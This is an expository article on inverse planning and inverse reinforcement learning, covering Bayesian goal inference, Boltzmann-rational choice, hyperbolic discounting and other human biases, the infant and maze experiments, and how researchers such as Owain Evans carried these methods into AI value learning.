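# Inverse planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the modelling of human biases

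## How goals are inferred from behaviour

Inverse planning is a method for inferring what someone wants and believes from what they do. The observer assumes that the person planned their actions, then works out which goals and beliefs would have led a planner to act that way. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, describe it as a standard cognitive model of theory of mind, the everyday ability to infer other people's mental states from their actions. In their example, Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one, and onlookers infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and likes it best. Computer scientists study a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which they compute a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. A reward function gives each state or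 action a number for how much the agent wants it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat the two names as labels for one approach in two settings. AI safety researchers took an interest in this approach because people find it hard to write down what they value, and a machine that could learn it by observation would not need them to.

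Suppose someone walks from their house to a cafe that has already closed. Steinhardt and Evans use this case, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, to show how much the goal inferred from an action depends on what the observer assumes the actor knows. An observer who allows that the walker may not have known the cafe was closed can conclude that the walker wanted a drink, whereas one who assumes the walker knew has to find another reason for the trip, such as that the walker likes walking.

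An observer can't tell from the walk alone how much the walker wants the drink. Let R be the value of the drink to the walker, c the effort of the walk, and p the probability that the walker assigns to the cafe being open. Setting out makes sense if pR is greater than c. The observer can therefore infer that pR is fairly large, but not the separate values of p and R. The walker may want the drink only mildly but be almost certain that the cafe is open, or may crave the drink and think the cafe is probably closed. If the observer fixes p at zero, no value of R explains the walk, and c must be negative, meaning that the walker finds the walk itself rewarding. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example. A person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation suggests a different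 preference.

### Markov decision processes and planners

To make such reasoning exact, researchers describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices that follow one another over time. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give it four parts:

- a set of states S, the ways the world can be (for the walker, positions along the street);
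- a set of actions A, such as a step in either direction;
- a transition function T, where T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, where R(s,a) is the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Planning means finding the policy that brings the most reward in the long run. Most models multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

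The quantity that links a single action to a distant goal is Q(s,a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts in the best possible way afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q(s′,a′)

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. For someone who wants coffee, a step along the pavement brings no immediate reward, but it has a high Q-value if there is coffee at the end of the street. An observer can therefore treat the step as evidence that the person wants coffee.

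In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in, which rules out the walker's error. As Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, MDP models cannot represent beliefs that differ from the true state of the world. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent them, because it adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action. The agent does not see the state directly, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and updates it by the laws of probability as observations come in. The walker might leave home with a probability of 0.9 on "open", read the sign on the door, lower it to almost zero and turn round. Turning round is also evidence about the walker's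 goal, since a person walking for pleasure would have less reason to stop there. Kaelbling and colleagues add that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, so a person may also walk over just to find out whether the place is open.

In IRL, the observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward function, and watches a demonstrator, the person or simulated agent whose behaviour supplies the data. A planner turns the demonstrator's reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and they include in it all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming,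 Human Biases*, use nearly the same definition, but their planner also takes a description of the environment, so that one planner can produce behaviour in many different environments. Under either definition, the observer sees only the behaviour, and has to know or assume something about the planner to infer anything about the reward from it.

### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

The simplest assumption is that the planner is perfect and always picks the action with the highest Q-value. It breaks down on very ordinary data. Take a person who eats at a donut shop on two days and at a vegetarian cafe on a third, with the same options and the same information each time. A perfect planner with a fixed preference for either place would never produce that record. Researchers therefore usually assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, or "noisily rational", and chooses each action with a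 probability that rises with its value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(αQ(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions gives probabilities. The number α (some papers write β) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At α = 0, every action is equally likely. As α goes to infinity, the person always takes the best action. In between, the better an action is, the more likely the person is to choose it. With two options whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on behaviour as doubling α, so an observer cannot infer the scale of a person's rewards separately from α.

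Versions of the rule differ in how the person anticipates their own later choices. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute Q as if every later choice will be the best one, although the rule predicts occasional slips. In the model of Evans and colleagues, the person allows for noise in their own later choices.

With a choice rule in hand the observer can apply Bayes' rule to reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this because a typical IRL problem has too little information for a single answer. They draw a small MDP in which a high reward at any one of three different states would explain the same policy. So they return a probability for each candidate reward function:

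P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × … × P(aₙ|sₙ,R)

P(R) is the prior, the observer's belief about R before seeing any behaviour. It can be flat or include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that peaks at zero if most states probably have negligible reward, and one that peaks at the high and low ends of the range if the task has a few goals. The product on the right also depends on the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that what the person does in a given state does not depend on the time or on what they did before.

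Suppose a person chooses between the donut shop and the cafe. Under hypothesis D, the donut shop is worth 2 to the person and the cafe 1. Under hypothesis C, the values are reversed. Let α = 1 and let each hypothesis have a prior probability of 0.5. The person makes a single choice with nothing after it, so the Q-value of each option equals its worth, and the probability of a donut visit under D is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73.

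| Hypothesis | Worth of donut shop | Worth of cafe | P(donut visit) | P(cafe visit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

After one donut visit, the posterior probability of D is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), which is 0.73 again. Now take two donut visits and one cafe visit. Hypothesis D gives this record a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144, and C gives it 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053. The posterior for D is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.053), and the answer is once more 0.73. Each donut visit multiplies the odds in favour of D by e, about 2.72, and each cafe visit divides them by the same amount, so the cafe visit has cancelled one of the donut visits. Ten donut visits and nine cafe visits would also give 0.73. In this simple form the inference is a matter of counting, and the surplus is all that counts. (Evans and colleagues use the same record of two visits and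 one in their gridworld, a simulated neighbourhood on a grid, where the route is evidence too.)

### Random error and systematic bias

An observer who reasons in this way treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. If D is true, the calculation can only treat the cafe visit as a slip. This assumption is still widely used, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a program infers from their choices how much reward each answer deserves, usually with the Boltzmann rule for two options. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β amounts to assuming that people's deviations come from uniform random noise and not from bias.

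*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. It needs the right values to make its errors in the right proportions. The rule therefore doesn't describe a limited mind either, because it allows errors only in the final choice of action, whereas a real person can err earlier by forgetting something, miscalculating or failing to think far enough ahead.

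For any α above zero, the best action is also the most probable one, so when a choice is repeated many times, whatever a person does most often will look like what they value most. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and considers the smoking regrettable. If the two options differ in worth by 1, as in the donut example, and α = 1, then after thirty days of smoking the inferred odds that this person prefers to smoke are e³⁰ to one, or about ten trillion to one. More days of smoking would only raise those odds, even though the same model would predict very well whether the person smokes the next day.

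The smoker's behaviour is an example of systematic bias, a consistent pattern of departures from the best action. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulate, but systematic errors don't, because they lean in the same direction. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate how long a task will take the planning fallacy. An observer who knows about it can infer that the student wanted to finish earlier. If the observer treats all errors as random noise, they have no reason to prefer that explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

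Hyperbolic discounting is the bias that researchers on this subject have modelled most explicitly. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward at delay d by

1/(1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. Take k = 1 and count the delay in days. A hundred dollars now is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. Move both offers thirty days into the future. The $100 is now worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110, on day 31, is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. As the days pass the preference reverses. The two offers are level when the $100 is nine days away (100/10 against 110/11, both 10), and from then on the smaller, sooner sum looks better. The value k = 1 is severe, and serves to keep the arithmetic easy, but for these two sums any k above 0.1 produces a reversal.

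The constant discount factor γ of the standard MDP can never produce this reversal, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. One extra day of waiting always multiplies the value by the same γ, so the person compares 100 with 110γ whether the money is a day or a year away. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the example of people who commit to healthy eating from tomorrow and have a donut today. It also notes that some people pay to take options away from themselves, as when they hire a trainer to force them out of bed at six. A person who could simply follow through on yesterday's plan would have no reason to pay for that. Experiments with money may not measure such impatience well. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an economics working paper, reports that many studies have found that people discount money hyperbolically,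 but that critics doubt whether choices about money reveal time preferences at all.

Because of the reversal, an observer who asks a month in advance records a preference for $110, while one who watches on the day records a preference for $100. When pooled under the Boltzmann rule, the two observations cancel out, like a donut visit and a cafe visit. The person then looks erratic, even though anyone who knew k could have predicted both choices.

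### Ambitious value learning

How much such errors matter depends on how the inferred reward function will be used. Ambitious value learning is the attempt to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function (a reward function in the sense used above) that represents human values accurately enough for a superhuman system to maximise it without further correction. The system is then supposed to make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, contrasts this with imitation learning, which at best matches human performance.

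A system that imitates people can copy their mistakes and be no worse than they are. To do better, it must depart from human behaviour in the right places, which requires separating what people do because they want the result from what they do by mistake. If its utility function treats a smoker's daily cigarette as something the smoker wants, a more capable system will supply cigarettes more reliably. Shah therefore argues, in the discussion below the essay, that the project needs a good mistake model, an assumption about how people's behaviour departs from what they want. The Boltzmann rule is one such model. A commenter suggested that the machine could first learn how people want their lives to go, then infer the rest of their values from the lives they preferred. Shah replied that this also contains a mistake model, which assumes that people may be wrong in anything they do but not in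 what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most, though it could still be false. The commenter answered that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, too.

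## Inverse planning in psychology and inverse reinforcement learning in computer science, 1998 to 2014

Computer scientists and psychologists developed this way of inferring goals within a few years of each other. The computer scientists mostly wanted machines that could learn a task by watching an expert, while the psychologists wanted to explain how people understand one another. The two groups used almost the same equations but tested them against different things, which matters to anyone who hopes to use either method to learn what people value.

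### The founding papers of IRL

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In his version, as Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the observer has a record of both what the agent could sense and what it did. Russell had animals in mind as well as machines. His references include studies of how horses change gait, how bees forage and how birds learn to sing, and in all of these cases the reward function is unknown.

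He also cited two economists, Thomas Sargent and John Rust. Economists had been doing something similar since the 1970s under the name of structural estimation. Rust's best-known study, from 1987, concerns Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine and do routine maintenance, or pay a large one-time cost to replace it. Rust estimated the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising. The economics course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* give "inverse reinforcement learning model" as another name for this kind of model.

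In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the policy is optimal, and asked which reward functions would make it optimal. If rewards attach to states, the answer is a list of inequalities, one for each state s and each action a that the demonstrator could have taken there instead:

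Σ [T(s,π(s),s′) − T(s,a,s′)] V(s′) ≥ 0

Here π(s) is the action the demonstrator takes in s, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward from s′ onwards under the same policy. The inequality means that taking a instead would not increase V(s′) on average.

Many reward functions can satisfy these conditions. Suppose a street has three positions, home, corner and cafe, and a person walks to the cafe and stays there. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three positions explain the walk, and so do 0, 0 and 100, or 1, 2 and 3. Rewards of zero everywhere also explain it, because all policies are then equally good. The walk rules out some rewards, such as 5, 0 and 1, under which the person should have stayed at home, but many still fit. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with noticing it in 1998, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification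 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still put it first among the reasons IRL is difficult.

Ng and Russell chose, from the reward functions that fit the observed policy, the one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find it efficiently by solving a linear programme. The rule is a heuristic that nothing in the observed behaviour supports. Ramachandran and Amir later proved that, for a fully specified optimal policy, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero, so the rule amounts to an assumption about what rewards are like.

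Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by setting a weaker goal. Their algorithm uses IRL as a step towards copying an expert, and they proved that it ends with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function. The algorithm may never recover that reward function, but this matters little to someone who wants a machine to drive or fly as an expert does.

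Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate reward functions and weights them by probability. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that an observer can act on this mixture by computing the mean reward function and planning for that. This works because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over all the candidates equals its value under the mean reward. In the donut example, after one donut visit the mean reward is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73 for the donut shop and 1.27 for the cafe, so a machine acting for this person would choose the donut shop.

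They tested the method on simulated agents in randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One kind of agent had learned a slightly suboptimal policy by trial and error. The other looked ahead a fixed number of steps, slightly too few to act optimally. For both, Bayesian IRL recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies based on its inferred rewards lost less value. The short-sighted agent makes a systematic error in the sense used above, but a mild one, so the method's success with it is only weak evidence that the method would work for people with stronger biases.

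Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas and colleagues introduced in 2008, moves the noise from single actions to whole paths. Many random ways of behaving would reproduce the demonstrator's average behaviour, and the method selects the one that assumes least beyond that. Where actions have certain outcomes, the result is

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

Suppose three equally good routes lead to a station. One goes left at the first junction. The other two go right together and divide at a second junction. A traveller who applies the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, takes the left route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues gives each route a probability of one third. They applied it to the routes of taxi drivers to predict the drivers' destinations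 and road preferences.

### Infants and the expectation of efficiency

The psychological work grew out of experiments with infants. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a coloured circle jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers moved the obstacle out of the way. The circle then either made the same curved jump or went straight to the object. The infants looked longer at the curved jump, which researchers take as a sign that it surprised them. A second group, who had first watched the circle make the same jump with no obstacle in its path, looked equally long at both. The first group seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest route the surroundings allowed.

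In a later study by Gergely's group, infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, most of the infants also used their heads a week later. When she had wrapped herself in a blanket and could not use her hands, only a few did, and the rest pressed the box by hand. Infants apparently treat an odd method as part of the goal only if the person could have used an easier one.

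Gergely and Csibra described the infants' reasoning almost as a deduction from the premise that agents are rational. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2005, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe objected that such cases involve too much uncertainty for deduction to work. They replaced deduction with Bayes' rule and a planner that follows the Boltzmann rule. They named their account inverse planning by analogy with "inverse graphics", a term vision researchers often use for seeing because the brain has to work back from an image to the scene that produced it. In simulations, the model reproduced the pattern of results in both infant experiments.

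To get finer measurements than infants can provide, they told sixteen adults about a mouse that had learned to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese. The adults watched four runs from different starting points, and after each one rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new start. In one condition the runs were all fairly direct, and in the other the mouse always went first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. People who saw the detours at first expected the direct path, but became more confident of the detour with every run. The model shows the same gradual shift, because its prior gives simple goals a higher probability but each detour is more probable under a more complex goal. The researchers used the same data to fit the curve that converts the model's odds into ratings, so only the shape of the agreement is evidence.

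### The maze experiments of 2007 and 2009

An observer who uses inverse planning needs a list of possible goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, compared three ways of drawing up that list in two experiments, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, extended the comparison to three experiments and added a rival that does no planning. They start from a woman who is walking down a street and suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand. Their models correspond to these explanations:

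- The single-goal model allows one fixed destination and treats every detour as noise.
- The changing-goal model adds a chance, at each step, that the agent adopts a new destination.
- The subgoal model allows the agent to have a place to visit on the way.
- The heuristic ignores everything but the latest step and picks the goal that the agent has just moved towards.

In the first 2009 experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The experimenters described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the viewers chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it on a nine-point scale. The models penalized a straight step by 1, a diagonal step by √2 and standing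 still by 1, so a rational alien would take the shortest route to its goal without stopping.

People's ratings depended on the paths the alien could have taken as well as the one it took. A and B lay in the upper and lower right corners. When the wall was solid, the alien had to go over the top to reach either, so an alien that did this was equally likely to be heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap, people who saw the same movement rated B much lower, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The planning models capture this because they compare the path taken with the paths that were available.

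In the second experiment, 16 other people saw the complete path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel up to four times to a single marked goal, then rated whether it would go directly or through a particular midpoint if it started somewhere new. The table gives the average correlation between each model and the viewers' ratings, calculated with a resampling method that guards against overfitting.

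| Model | Goal during the path (16 people) | Goal in retrospect (16 people) | Future path (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic's correlation comes within 0.01 of the best model's, so the high correlation is not in itself much evidence of planning. On most paths, the goal an agent has just stepped towards is also the one a planner would be pursuing. Baker and his co-authors therefore separately examined moments when the latest steps pointed equally to A and B, but the alien had earlier gone round a wall rather than through a gap in it. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning models reproduced this preference, while the heuristic gave the two about equal ratings, so these few trials are better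 evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlation.

No single set of possible goals matched viewers' judgments best in every experiment. In the third experiment, the changing-goal model failed because it treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes later. Viewers took a repeated detour through the same spot as a sign of a plan, especially when the detour was long. The authors suggest that viewers also infer which kind of goal the agent has. In support, they calculated how probable each experiment's animations were under each model. In every experiment, the model that made the animations most probable also best matched viewers' judgments.

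The fitted noise levels bear more directly on the problem of error. In the first experiment, the single-goal model did best with a β of 0.5, which implies a very erratic alien, whereas the changing-goal model could use a β of 2. The single-goal model could account for a change of direction only as noise. A richer set of goals could explain some of this apparent noise as purposeful behavior, but a long enough string of subgoals will fit any path. The Bayesian model limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so an observer accepts one only when a simple goal would leave too much of the path to chance.

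### Beliefs, helping and hindering

The maze models assume that the alien knows the whole maze. The 2009 paper described an extension to POMDPs, in which the observer would infer beliefs and goals together, and noted that exact planning in POMDPs is intractable. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum presented a working version in 2011 under the name Bayesian theory of mind. Their scene has a hungry student, two parking spots and three food trucks that might occupy them. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks on until the far spot comes into view, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Onlookers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although that truck never appears. In the 2017 paper introduced above, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues added inferences about what the agent can see. In both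 studies the model's inferences closely matched people's judgments, and the match was closer for desires than for beliefs.

People also read goals that concern other people. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), whose authors included Owain Evans and Noah Goodman, defined helping by means of the other agent's reward:

R(helper) = ρ × expected R(other) − cost of the helper's action

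An agent is helpful when ρ is positive and hinders when it is negative. The definition doesn't depend on any particular movement, so pushing someone towards a flower, clearing a boulder and stepping aside can all count as helping. Twenty adults watched a large and a small agent in 24 maze scenarios, each stopped at four points, and judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small one. The inverse planning model correlated with their judgments at 0.83, against 0.77 for a model built from ten visual cues such as distance and change of distance. The gap was wider for helping (0.86 against 0.67) and hindering (0.81 against 0.66). When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue-based model to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

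In one scenario the small agent was a step away from the room with its flower when the large agent came up from below, pushed it one step forward and left. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it as help, because the small agent would soon have arrived anyway and pushing it took effort. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg have since used inverse planning to judge whether someone meant to help, and a separate simulation of what would have happened otherwise to judge whether they actually helped.

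### What each field counted as success

In IRL, a method succeeds if the machine ends up behaving well. Ron Parr, a computer scientist at Brown University, gives the goal as producing "similarly optimal behavior" in *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), his lecture slides on Ng and Russell's paper. When the demonstrator is a simulated agent, researchers can also measure how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones, which they already know. When the demonstrator is a human, they can test only the machine's behavior, and a wrong reward function can pass that test. On the street with the cafe, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 produce the same walk as rewards of 1, 2 and 3. But if the cafe burned down, a person with the second set would walk to the corner, while a person with the first would have no reason to go anywhere. Ramachandran and Amir recommend learning rewards because a machine can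 use them to make a new plan when the environment changes, but good performance in the old environment doesn't show that the machine has learned the right rewards.

In psychology, a model succeeds if it gives the answers that people give, including their wrong ones. The experimenters drew each path in the maze experiments with a goal in mind. On some paths, the alien was heading for B but went round a wall that had a gap in it. Viewers favoured A until the alien turned. A model that favoured B before the turn would have been right about the alien's goal but scored worse, because it disagreed with the viewers. Baker and colleagues knew that they had changed the test. Their 2009 paper criticises earlier models based on rationality, including Ng and Russell's, because nobody had compared them with human judgments.

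The psychologists knew of IRL from the start. In their 2005 paper they cited Ng and Russell and described IRL as perhaps the closest existing method to how people reason, but objected that the goals people attribute have far more structure than its utility functions. Neither the 2007 paper nor *Help or Hinder* cites any work on IRL, but the 2009 article in *Cognition*, which came between them, lists "inverse reinforcement learning" among its keywords and gives it as another name for inverse planning. In a related psychological study from 2011, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp trace their model to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on choice. There is less sign that computer scientists were interested in the psychology. Russell's 1998 paper cites work in biology and economics but none of the infant studies, although the best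 known of them had appeared three years earlier. Evans and Goodman, who came from the psychological side, later brought the two literatures together in their work with Andreas Stuhlmüller on biased agents.

For value learning, it matters that the maze studies didn't record anyone's actions. The experimenters drew the paths, and the data are ratings by people who watched. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore evidence that observers assume a roughly rational agent, but not that real agents are roughly rational. Baker and colleagues make this distinction too. They grant that people may act irrationally in many situations, and compare the observer's model of other people with intuitive physics, in which people predict the motion of objects by rules that are simpler than the true ones and sometimes false. People may also be unusually good at walking through mazes. If onlookers see someone smoke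 every day and conclude that the person must enjoy it, a model that gives the same answer is a good model of the onlookers, even if the smoker wants to quit.

How much the two kinds of model differ depends on how observers interpret other people's actions. Some psychologists hold that observers apply a theory of rational action, while others hold that they simulate the other person by using their own planning process with that person's goals. If people simulate, an accurate model of the observer would include the observer's own planner, biases included, and so would partly describe how people act. Baker and colleagues pointed out that inverse planning is compatible with both accounts. They proposed to test the accounts by measuring how observers themselves plan in a given setting and checking whether a model that inverts those plans predicts how the same observers interpret others.

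## How cognitive scientists and their methods entered AI safety

Many of the links between the maze studies and AI safety came through people who had worked at MIT with Joshua Tenenbaum, a co-author of those studies. One of them, Owain Evans, moved from inferring goals to inferring preferences after *Help or Hinder*. In *Learning Structured Preferences* (2012), Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum pointed out that earlier models gave each goal or object its own value, which fails for things that people use together. How much someone values bicycle wheels, for example, depends on whether they have a frame, and vice versa.

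They borrowed three utility functions from economics textbooks, each for a bundle of A units of one good and B of another. In one of their scenarios, John chooses a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four and two. A year later he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise. If he values both kinds of day equally (α = 0.5), the new offers are worth:

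| How the goods interact | Utility | 5 beach, 5 cruise | 8 beach, 2 cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda | αA + (1 − α)B | 5 | 5 |
| Complements, such as wheels and frames | min(αA, (1 − α)B) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas: a mixture is best, but more of either helps | A^α × B^(1−α) | 5 | 4 |

An onlooker doesn't know α. If the days are substitutes, John's first choice implies only that α is below two thirds (ignoring noise), so the model averages over the values that remain. Bergen and colleagues put such questions to 480 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The respondents seemed to treat complements differently from the other goods, but showed no sign of distinguishing substitutes from Cobb-Douglas goods. Two rules of thumb that calculate no utilities, such as taking the bundle with the most of the preferred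 good, matched the answers about as well as the model did. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people reason with utilities. As in the maze studies, the respondents were judging somebody else's preferences.

Evans took his doctorate in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy, with Roger White as advisor. His 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, draws on both inverse planning and IRL. One chapter deals with people who have false beliefs or are inconsistent over time, and another returns to the economists' utility functions. Before these chapters, he distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones. Anyone who wants a machine to act on the inferred preferences has to choose between the two, though a psychologist modelling onlookers does not.

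Andreas Stuhlmüller finished a doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences the same year, supervised by Noah Goodman and Tenenbaum. He studied probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run. Given a program's output, an inference algorithm works out which choices probably led to it. In *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, Stuhlmüller modelled reasoning about reasoning by nesting one program that draws inferences inside another. An observer who models a planner has to reason about the planner's reasoning in this way. Stuhlmüller then joined Goodman's laboratory at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher.

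In December 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman presented one of their first joint papers on biased agents at a workshop called *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning*. The workshop's four organisers were Gershman, Lieder, Goodman and Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist then at Berkeley. They wanted to bring computer scientists together with psychologists and neuroscientists who study how people reason with limited time and computing power.

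### The grant for "Inferring Human Values"

By then Evans had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded his work there with a $227,212 grant for a project called "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, Kumar (2016) describes what he had committed to do and his progress after about a year.

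The project summary begins with the observation that algorithms for inferring preferences assume optimal planning, while people procrastinate and plan routes worse than Google Maps does. Evans proposed to develop algorithms that would learn people's preferences despite these flaws. He would test them on real-world data and compare their inferences with people's judgments of their own preferences. He also promised to investigate whether the approach "could enable an AI to learn the entirety of human values".

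The first year's results were narrower. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had written two papers in which a program inferred the preferences of simulated agents with false beliefs or known biases. To check the program, they worked with Daniel Hawthorne, a Stanford psychologist who helped them survey hundreds of people on Mechanical Turk. Respondents read about someone's behaviour and judged what that person wanted. According to Kumar, the team treated these judgments as a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations, because the algorithms were still primitive.

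This was the same test the psychologists had used, and passing it shows only that a program agrees with onlookers. The comparison promised in the grant was with what people say about their own preferences. That would have been closer to what value learning needs, though people can be wrong about themselves too. None of the work Kumar lists addresses the question about human values as a whole. Evans came nearest in a 2017 essay with Jacob Steinhardt on the pitfalls of IRL, but that essay is mainly about obstacles.

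AI safety was only one reason for the research. In the slides for a conference talk on the 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues also mention economists and psychologists who want to know how people weigh work against leisure, and companies that recommend films, jobs or dates. In the long term, the researchers hoped for systems that understand people's preferences well enough to help with high-stakes decisions in new circumstances.

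### A textbook for recruits

In spring 2016 Evans began *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2016), an interactive online textbook at agentmodels.org, written with Stuhlmüller and colleagues. It teaches readers to write rational and biased agents as short programs, which they can edit and run in the browser. The book uses WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language embedded in JavaScript that Stuhlmüller had helped to create, and webppl-agents, a library the team wrote for the book.

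A reader might write a program in which a person has a randomly chosen liking for donuts and picks a place to eat by the Boltzmann rule. The reader then enters the fact that the person went to the donut shop, and WebPPL computes the probability of each possible liking given that choice. To study a procrastinator, the reader changes the lines that describe how the person plans. The inference code stays the same, so trying out a new bias takes little work.

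According to Kumar, the authors wanted to explain their method to AI researchers at length, since the conference papers had been short. They also wanted to reach people who knew mathematics and programming but little about AI, hoping that some would go on to work on AI safety. Their evidence that such texts attract recruits was anecdotal and came from blog posts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, and from *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and The ProbMods Contributors (2016), an online textbook of cognitive science that also uses WebPPL. The Future of Humanity Institute announced the book and advertised internships in AI safety in the same notice, where it credited the money to FLI and a second donor, Alexander Tamas.

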